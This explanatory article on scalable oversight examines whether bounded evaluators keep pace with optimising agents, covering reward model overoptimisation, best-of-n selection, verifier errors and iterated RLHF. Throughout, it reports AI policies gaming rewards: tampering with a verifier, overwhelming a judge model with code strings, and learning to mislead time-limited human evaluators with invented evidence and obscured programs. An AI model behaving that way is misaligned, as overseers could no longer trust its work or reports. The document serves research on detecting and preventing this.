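# Can bounded evaluators keep pace with the new cases that optimising agents create?

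## Why an optimising agent outruns a fixed evaluator

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can rarely write down everything they want a system to do. Instead, they score what it produces and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score comes from an evaluator, or judge, which can be a person, another AI model, or a fixed rule such as a suite of software tests. The system being scored is the agent, and its policy is how it currently chooses what to write or do. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how people, or AI models they trust, can keep supervising agents that know more or work faster than they do.

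A fixed evaluator can fall behind partly because training changes the agent, and with it the cases the evaluator has to judge. An evaluator that did well on last month's outputs may face outputs this month of a kind its makers never saw. Whether an evaluator with limited resources can keep up is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on which resources are limited.

### How a verdict shapes the agent

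Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent tries something and receives a number, called the reward. The training procedure then makes choices that led to high rewards more likely and those that led to low rewards less likely. This doesn't require showing the agent the right answer, but it does require a way to score every attempt.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of such a score. An AI model writes a solution to a mathematics problem. A smaller model reads the solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The share of favourable votes becomes the reward, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. Over many rounds, the first model drifts towards answers that win votes, which include most correct answers and any wrong answers that the smaller model mistakes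 for correct ones.

People are too slow to vote on every attempt in a long training run, so developers often use a reward model instead, which is trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the three steps of the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, developers train a language model to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of that model's answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning raises the language model's score under the reward model. An evaluator's verdict can also steer an agent without any training, as when a developer scores several drafts and releases only the best, or when a monitor blocks a command before the agent runs it.

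In the last step of the recipe, the reward model must score the answers of a policy that changes with every update, although it learned from the answers of the starting policy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the new answers may contain styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparison data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even if people supply unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, the reward model that best fits those comparisons will generally predict preferences about the current policy's answers less well than the one that best fits the current answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, these two reward models typically coincide only at the first training step. Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, which is hard to doubt.

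Agent-made distribution shift occurs when an agent's own learning or actions change the mix of cases to be judged. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined a similar term, "auto-induced distributional shift", for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They contrast this with a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, a shift the system did not cause. Auto-induced shift need not be harmful. A working collision alarm causes it by preventing the crashes it predicts.

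The same loop occurs in forecasting, where a prediction can alter what it predicts. For example, a bank's estimate of the risk that a borrower will default can change that risk. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies such predictions and observes that practitioners usually respond by retraining often. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that, in practice, the changes a learner causes are mixed with outside changes. This makes it harder to tell what share of new cases the agent has caused.

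An agent can create new cases in two ways. The first is to give a new output to an old question. A policy in training may answer a mathematics problem in a way that no earlier policy did, so the answer is new to the judge even though the problem is familiar. The second is to act and so reach a new situation. After a coding agent deletes a file, every later verdict concerns a project that would not otherwise have existed. Because a learner's actions affect which states it reaches, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) concluded that learners that copy an expert must have their loss measured on the states that their own policy reaches.

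A developer can discard a bad answer to an old question and ask again, but an action may be impossible to undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that much of learning theory excludes this problem by assuming that actions have no permanent effect, that no action is irreversible, or that someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. Sometimes the agent can also alter the evaluator itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, describes runs in which the policy could modify its verifier. Early attempts to cheat failed and the policy backed off, but later attempts succeeded.

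### Three budgets, and the verdict they fall short of

An evaluator can run short of looks, of revisions or of thinking time.

The query budget is how many cases, or how much of a case, the evaluator may examine. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert could judge the contract by reading all of it, but a full reading for every training label would be far too expensive. The same problem already occurs in software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company in which AI sped up coding while human review capacity stayed fixed. The company in effect extended its query budget by shifting towards AI review. The share of proposed code changes that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share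 that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The update budget is how often, and with how much new evidence, developers may retrain the evaluator or revise its rules. Ackermann and colleagues would ideally refit the reward model after every policy update, but they call this computationally infeasible and refit it only after a batch of updates. Collecting new human comparisons would also take time and money. An evaluator with an update budget of zero is a frozen judge, like the smaller model in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which did not change during training.

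Reasoning time is how long the evaluator may think about what it has examined. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave their human annotators 20 minutes for each question at each stage of review. Some judgements need far more time even when every fact is available, such as designing the best transit system, an example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Reasoning time and the amount the evaluator may examine do not make up for each other. A judge with a month to think can still miss a clause it was never allowed to read. In their mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count the judge's running time separately from the number of human judgements it calls on.

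All three budgets are limits relative to full-information evaluation, the verdict the evaluator would reach with all relevant facts and unlimited time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes this for a human judge as the answer a person would give after having their biases pointed out, getting access to all the knowledge in the world, and thinking for an arbitrarily long time. The essay connects this with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It also says that the notion may not be well defined for real people, and that some disagreements would probably remain even under these conditions.

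Nobody has such a verdict in practice. Researchers therefore use a stand-in to measure how far a limited evaluator falls short, and each stand-in leaves something out.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large "gold" reward model in place of a human to label pairs of outputs, then trains smaller reward models on those labels. The agent optimises a smaller model's score, called the proxy score, which should also raise the large model's score, called the gold score. Because the labels come from a model, they are cheap enough to measure how the two scores diverge. But this measures the gap between two models, and the large one makes errors of its own.

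Where a known correct answer exists, using it avoids that problem. Kenton and colleagues kept the reference answers out of debate training and used them only to check the judge. They acknowledge that anyone who had such answers in a real application would train on them directly. Reference answers are therefore available mainly where the judge is least needed. Comparing a solution with a reference answer also checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning would pass.

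Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor using regret, which is how much worse the agent does than a reference policy, here the mentor's own, totalled over the period studied. If a mentor would have handled 990 of 1,000 cases well and the agent handles 970 well, the regret is 20 cases. Plaut and colleagues actually compare the chances of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe, but the idea is the same. Learning theorists usually require only that average regret per step shrink towards zero, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they become increasingly rare. An agent can also have low regret and still perform poorly if its mentor is poor.

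Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to each question. This lets them prove exactly how many human judgements a procedure needs. Their proofs also cover an oracle whose answers vary at random. In both cases the oracle defines what counts as right, whereas a human rater can be wrong in a consistent direction.

### The best of n tries

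A small calculation shows how an agent can defeat a good evaluator without skill or ill will. In this example, a judge is right on 99% of ordinary outputs. The other 1% are flawed, and the judge scores each of them above every good output. The agent produces n independent outputs and submits the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling.

The winner is flawed if any of the n outputs is flawed. The chance that all n are good is 0.99^n, so the chance of a flawed winner is 1 − 0.99^n. If the developers then update the judge once, the update removes that flaw entirely, and the next flaw that the judge overrates occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

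| Tries (n) | Flawed winner before the update | Flawed winner after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Down each column, only the amount of search grows; the judge and the agent's way of producing outputs stay the same. At n = 500, the judge would still be 99% accurate on randomly chosen outputs, but nearly every output the agent submits is flawed. Accuracy on old cases is an average over what the agent ordinarily produces, whereas the agent submits the outputs that score highest. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes the same point in its definition of reward hacking, where the score may track the true reward under some base policy but diverge from it without limit in places that policy rarely visits.

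The table shows how much the update helps. A flaw with frequency p spoils about 63% of the winners once n reaches 1/p, so if an update leaves only flaws that are ten times rarer, n can grow tenfold before the failure rate returns to 63%. If the next flaw had occurred in 0.9% of outputs instead of 0.1%, the update would have lowered the failure rate at n = 100 only from 63% to 60%. Searches can also go far beyond the hundreds, as when Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with n as high as 60,000.

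Developers can also make much better use of a fixed number of queries by looking for the next flaw among the outputs that optimisation selects. After the update, a reviewer who inspects 100 random outputs has only a 10% chance of encountering the flaw, whereas one who inspects a single winner at n = 1,000 has a 63% chance, provided that a closer look reveals it.

*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes a real case in which one update removed one flaw. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These strings overwhelmed the model that judged part of the result, and the model then passed bad work. Adding a style check stopped the exploit in later experiments.

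The calculation assumes that some flaw always remains, and theory gives this some support. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. They prove that, across all possible randomised policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem guarantees that a harmful policy exists, but not that training will find it. In *Checking the Checkers*, exploitation depends on whether the policy can reach whatever triggers the judge's error. In practice, better judges have had fewer flaws, but still some. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reference panel agreed with the stronger of two judges 92% of the time. During training on medical questions, the panel still rejected 15–21% of the points that judge newly credited,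 although the share did not grow.

The calculation also holds the flaw rate constant as the agent searches harder. This may make the judge look more reliable than it is, since *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger generators more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks.

The example makes the harsher assumption that the judge scores flawed outputs above all good ones. Some judges do reward flaws. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. But many judges merely overlook flaws. If the judge in the example gave flawed and good outputs the same score, and the agent picked among them at random, the winner would be flawed 1% of the time, whatever the value of n. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor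 and Narayanan, 2024) studies this milder case, in which an agent resamples until an output passes a pass/fail test. If 20% of a model's attempts are right and pass, while 5% are wrong and pass, then 80% of accepted answers are right, and more resampling neither raises nor lowers that figure.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied best-of-n selection to models that control robots. Across all 60 cases with an imperfect judge, increasing the number of tries from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%; a perfect judge would have raised it to 49.8%. In one group of tasks, which the paper singles out because the effect was strong there, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 tries to 70% at 75. More search usually helped, but in some cases it did harm.

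Evaluator errors do more harm in training than in sampling, because training changes how often flawed outputs occur. Reward hacking, which means raising the evaluator's score by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task well, can grow even when the evaluator's only errors are missed flaws. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a simplified, noise-free model of training with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and gives them all the same reward. If p is the share of responses that pass and q is the share of passing responses that are wrong, the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q). In an invented example, if p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

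Two forces act on q in their analysis. First, wrong responses pull on each training update in proportion to their share among the passing ones, so a larger q tends to make q grow further. Second, the adjustment that favours correct responses over rejected ones may spill over and favour wrong-but-passing responses even more than correct ones. This spillover can also work in the opposite direction, and if it is strong enough, q shrinks.

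Moya and colleagues also prove that the complete training record, with every prompt, response and verdict, looks statistically the same whether or not the verifier is accepting wrong responses. A monitor with access only to this record therefore cannot determine whether the verifier is accepting them, regardless of how much computation it uses. In their experiments, audits that determined whether some accepted responses were actually correct gave enough information to reduce accepted errors while correct responses increased, but the audits required additional queries.

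## A reward model trained once and never updated

The simplest frozen evaluator is a reward model that developers train once, on outputs from the starting policy, and do not update as the policy changes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) includes an early example from Atari video games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model kept rising while its score in the game fell sharply.

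Unlike video games, written answers have no built-in score, so Gao and colleagues used their gold model to judge them. The model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It labelled pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, written by a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 of these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised the policy against a proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The proxy's update budget was zero, and its query budget was the number of labels.

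### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved the policy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs. It is zero if the policy has not changed. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

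They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The gold score R then followed these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly it erodes. Gao and colleagues found both forms by trial and error, but the best-of-n form, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

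With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve gives the following scores.

| Drafts (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts, and returns to zero at d = α/β = 5. Most of the gain comes from the first ten drafts, and losing all of it would take more drafts than anyone would sample. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The two methods' distances are not comparable,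 however, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, though by less. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, half of every apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues mainly blame rules that hold in the training data but fail outside it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy might keep rewarding length well after it stopped helping.

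Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, but β fell smoothly as proxies grew, so with larger proxies the gold score peaked higher and at a larger d. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise it from 1.4 to 1.8. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced its decline, but α and β did not vary consistently with the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same labels did no better than one, but one pass over four times as many labels did much better.

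Policy size had little effect on how far optimisation could go before the gold score began to fall. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, though, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

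### What more labels buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of label count with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. Across ten training sets for the smallest proxy, the square-root form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the evidence for preferring the square root came only from the tests on larger proxies.

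Their theory gives one reason for such slow growth. Suppose that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve. Comparisons then give no information about responses they don't include, so a policy can do no better than pick the best response they do include. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of these exceeds the mean by at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations on average. A similar argument limits the gain from a KL divergence of K to √(2K) standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies, so once the labels set that limit, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks harm.

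If every labelled response is a candidate answer to every prompt, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 labels and 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as many labels raise the limit by about 37%, and doubling it from the 600-label level would take around a trillion labels. Real reward models learn from one response about similar ones, which this theory leaves out, so the numbers illustrate only the shape of the curve. The experiments support that shape, but they used a model in place of human raters and did not train the policy with reinforcement learning.

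Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using choices made by the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the evidence that performance rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula. The problem persists without a separate reward model because the policy still learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

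### Low error does not guarantee low regret

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on such a test would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found a clear counterexample in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, varying only the random seeds. On a summarisation task, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two of these models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different outputs more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's outputs.

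Suppose that true rewards run from 0 to 1 and that a reward model scores every reply correctly except one, whose true reward is 0 but which the model scores just above 1. If the starting policy writes that reply once in 10,000 replies, the model's average error on test replies is only about 0.0001. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will write only that reply, so its regret per reply will be 1, the worst possible.

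Low error does guarantee low regret if the test data include every possible reply often enough. Suppose every possible reply makes up at least a share p of the test data, and the average error is ε. For the optimised policy to prefer a worse reply to the best one, the model's errors on those two replies must add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. Each error counts towards the average with a weight of at least p, so their sum, and therefore the regret, cannot exceed ε/p. In the example, p and ε are both about 0.0001, so the bound is about 1 and gives no guarantee. The bound is much looser for language. A 100-word reply in which each word had a one-in-ten chance of coming next has a probability of 10^−100, and no achievable test error is small enough to keep ε/p low.

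Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Ackermann and colleagues describe a mismatch between the starting policy's answers and the current policy's answers, and this mismatch can keep training from reaching the best policy, however many comparisons and training steps developers use. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to, instead of by its prediction error.

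A proxy can also be wrong in a smooth, ordinary way, without a single freak reply like the one in the example. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests in small artificial worlds, such as grid mazes, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised a proxy harder. They explain the fall geometrically. Each reward points in a direction through the space of possible behaviours, and as long as the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the first steps usually improve both. Once the agent reaches a limit on what it can do, it has to move along that limit, which can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

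Suppose an agent divides an hour between working, flattering its evaluator and idling. The true reward is the number of minutes worked, but the proxy also gives two points for each minute of flattery. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two minutes of flattery for every minute of work. Both increase until the hour is full, with 20 minutes of work and 40 of flattery. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing work with flattery, and it ends up doing no work. The error in the proxy is the same throughout, but optimising the proxy starts to reduce the true reward only when there is no idle time left.

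### Human evaluators with three minutes

In the experiments described so far, a model or a formula stood in for the human evaluator. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimisation against a frozen proxy also makes outputs harder for people to judge. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. To approximate full-information evaluation, the study used answers from several readers with no time limit for the reading task and a much larger set of software tests for the programming task.

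Wen and colleagues trained two models on a reading task, one against a task-specific reward model and the other against a general reward model of human preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests. Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right.

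| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In one case, the evaluators did worse than chance. They worked at least as long as before: on the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Models trained on the true reward instead became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

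In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training setup may have caused much of this. In the reading task, the reward model scored arguments without access to the passage, and the policy received only the beginning, which was too little to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. When the critics reran training against the general reward model with the full passage, a newer language model and revised prompts, accuracy rose to more than 70% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not rerun the other two setups or repeat the human study. The original team replied that it had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because a hurried person can't check a long text either.

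The human evaluators did have the passage, so the finding that they accepted more wrong answers still holds for the answers they saw. The criticism concerns how those answers were produced. When neither the reward model nor the policy can read the text, the policy can do little except sound convincing, and the reward model can reward only that. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the reward model's query budget is cut to almost nothing, but is weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers would normally supply the text. The programming task had milder problems of this kind, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, and the critics doubt that these explain most of its result.

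### Staying close, using several judges, stopping early

The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to how much likelier the current policy makes an output than the starting policy did. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a penalty alone could eliminate the decline in the gold score, but only when it was so strong that much of the policy's improvement was lost.

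How well a KL penalty works depends on how large the proxy's rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose that one reply in a million has a proxy score a million points too high. A policy that gives such replies one time in 1,000 raises its average proxy score by about 1,000 points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.006. The other 999 replies are no better than before, so almost none of the gain is real. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a one-in-a-million error would be less than five points, and the same change in policy would raise the average score by only about 0.005 points.

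An ensemble replaces the single reward model with several and uses their disagreement as a warning. Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with five proxies, which differed only in their random seeds, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. They scored each output either by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the gold score did not decline under either rule, and it ended about 30% higher than with a single proxy, or about 75% higher with flipped labels. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty removed the decline with no noticeable loss of performance, and the penalty was only one-twentieth as strong as the one a single proxy had needed.

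An ensemble can reduce the effect of randomly flipped labels, because different models tend to absorb them differently. It helps less with errors that all its models share. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and found that ensembles beat single models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but that some reward hacking survived. Summaries became too long when the goal was quality and too short when it was factual accuracy, and every member of the ensemble gave these summaries high scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on mathematics problems against a group of evaluator models at first became more accurate. With longer training, the group's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

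Stopping early would avoid the decline altogether, if developers knew when to stop. They can't tell from the proxy score, because it keeps rising past the peak. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had the gold score, and Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to choose the best n for each proxy. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests roughly how the useful KL divergence should grow with the number of labels, but its constants depend on how far labels for one prompt carry over to another, which nobody knows in advance. Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule that provably prevents the decline, but it requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A developer without the true reward has to guess that bound, and a cautious guess means stopping sooner and giving up gains. Even perfect timing can't improve on the best result the proxy can produce,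 so the flattering agent would stop at 20 minutes of work, although it could have worked for 60.

Developers can get some of the missing information by having experts check a sample of outputs at several points during optimisation. In the table of best-of-n scores, the gold score falls by only 0.09 between 1,000 and 60,000 drafts. If gold scores vary between outputs with a standard deviation of 1, developers would need about 2,000 expert judgements at each of the two points to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. Because the peak is flat, stopping somewhat late also lowers the gold score only slightly. Reinforcement learning can take a policy well beyond the flat part, where the loss is larger and experts could detect it with a smaller sample, if they have enough time to avoid being fooled themselves.

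## Evaluators retrained in rounds as the agent changes

When the gold score begins to fall, developers can keep training the policy if they can have experts check its current answers. They add the checks to the training data and retrain the reward model before continuing. Researchers call repeated rounds of this process iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and the rounds give the evaluator an update budget.

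The practice goes back to early work on learning from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. They also trained some agents only on comparisons gathered at the start, and those agents did poorly. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues refreshed a language model's preference data roughly every week. Meta also gathered comparisons in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models (2023), using answers from the models' latest versions.

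In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trace the method's use in language models to Bai and colleagues, who wanted to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where data was scarce. They present their own work as the first systematic study of how over-optimisation changes from one round to the next.

### Four rounds of relabelling

Each round of the experiment had four steps:

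1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human labellers, chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A much smaller proxy reward model learned from these choices. It always started from the same pretrained model, so earlier rounds could affect it only through its training data.
4. Reinforcement learning optimised the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps, and the resulting policy wrote the answers for the next round.

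The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating this kind of training. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of each method with eight random seeds, except in one configuration, which used four seeds. Every 300 steps, they compared the proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions. The query budget was 1,000 comparisons a round, and the update budget was three revisions of the first reward model.

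From the second round on, developers have three choices to make:

- **Labels:** The proxy can learn from the newest 1,000 comparisons, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of 1,000 spread evenly over the rounds.
- **Reward models:** The policy can train against the newest proxy, against the average or the lowest of all the proxies' scores, or against a single model whose parameters are the average of theirs.
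- **Starting policy:** Reinforcement learning can begin again from the original policy, continue from the last round's policy, or begin from a blend of the last round's starting and finished policies.

In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, turning negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the original model each round, the gold score stayed positive at that KL divergence by the fourth round, whichever labels the proxy learned from. With pooled labels, the gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed each round. Gains flattened after the third round for most methods, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth for all of them.

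Pooling all labels gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Some of this advantage probably came from having more data, since the pooled proxy had 4,000 labels by the fourth round and the others had 1,000. If the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found also applied here, pooling would have put the proxy above it.

The number of labels can't explain the whole improvement, however. The proxies that learned from only the newest labels, or from an even sample, also avoided the collapse, even though they had no more labels in the fourth round than in the first. The difference was that later policies had written the answers. This is the study's cleanest evidence that fresh cases help, although the result for the newest labels rests on the configuration with four seeds. The study did not include a run with 4,000 labels on the original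 policy's answers, which would have shown how much freshness contributed to the pooled result.

Old labels probably stay useful because the policy again produces answers like those already labelled. If it restarts from the original model, it first writes ordinary answers, then answers like those of earlier rounds, and only then something new. Pooled labels cover all of these stages, whereas labels from the latest policy cover only the end.

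Combining reward models helped less than pooling labels. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their parameters clearly beat the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, using their average or lowest score came close to the pooled-label result by the fourth round. Using the average or lowest score requires running every proxy on every answer, which takes more memory and time during policy training. Pooling labels makes each reward model slower to train, and the slowdown grows with every round.

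### Where the policy restarts

Restarting from the original policy was the most robust option. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the two improved the average score in each round, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

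A better reward model can't easily repair a policy that has learned an exploit. Reinforcement learning can only favour some of the policy's own attempts over others, and after long optimisation those attempts become very similar. If all 16 attempts at an instruction contain the same exploit, a corrected reward model gives all 16 a low score, and there is no better attempt to reinforce. Restarting from the original policy helps because its answers still vary, so the corrected reward model can score some higher than others. Restarting also returns the KL divergence to zero, whereas continued training adds each round's movement to the last.

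Restarting the policy each round discards the previous round's training. After four rounds, the policy has trained for 24,000 steps, but the final policy contains the results of only the last 6,000. The other 18,000 served to produce answers worth labelling. Wolf and colleagues note that repeated restarts limit what further optimisation could gain. They expect that blending might eventually match or overtake restarting, and blending did improve considerably with the larger proxies. Blending depends on stopping each round before the policy is over-optimised, which again requires knowing where the gold score peaks.

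### Why some error remains

To look beyond average scores, Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy fell at first, then rose again as the policy moved beyond the answers in the training data. The rise was especially steep in the first round.

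Ideally, repeated retraining would lead to a reward model that no longer changes when developers optimise a policy against it and retrain it on the results. *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which retraining reaches such a stable point. One is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a small change in rewards can produce a very different policy.

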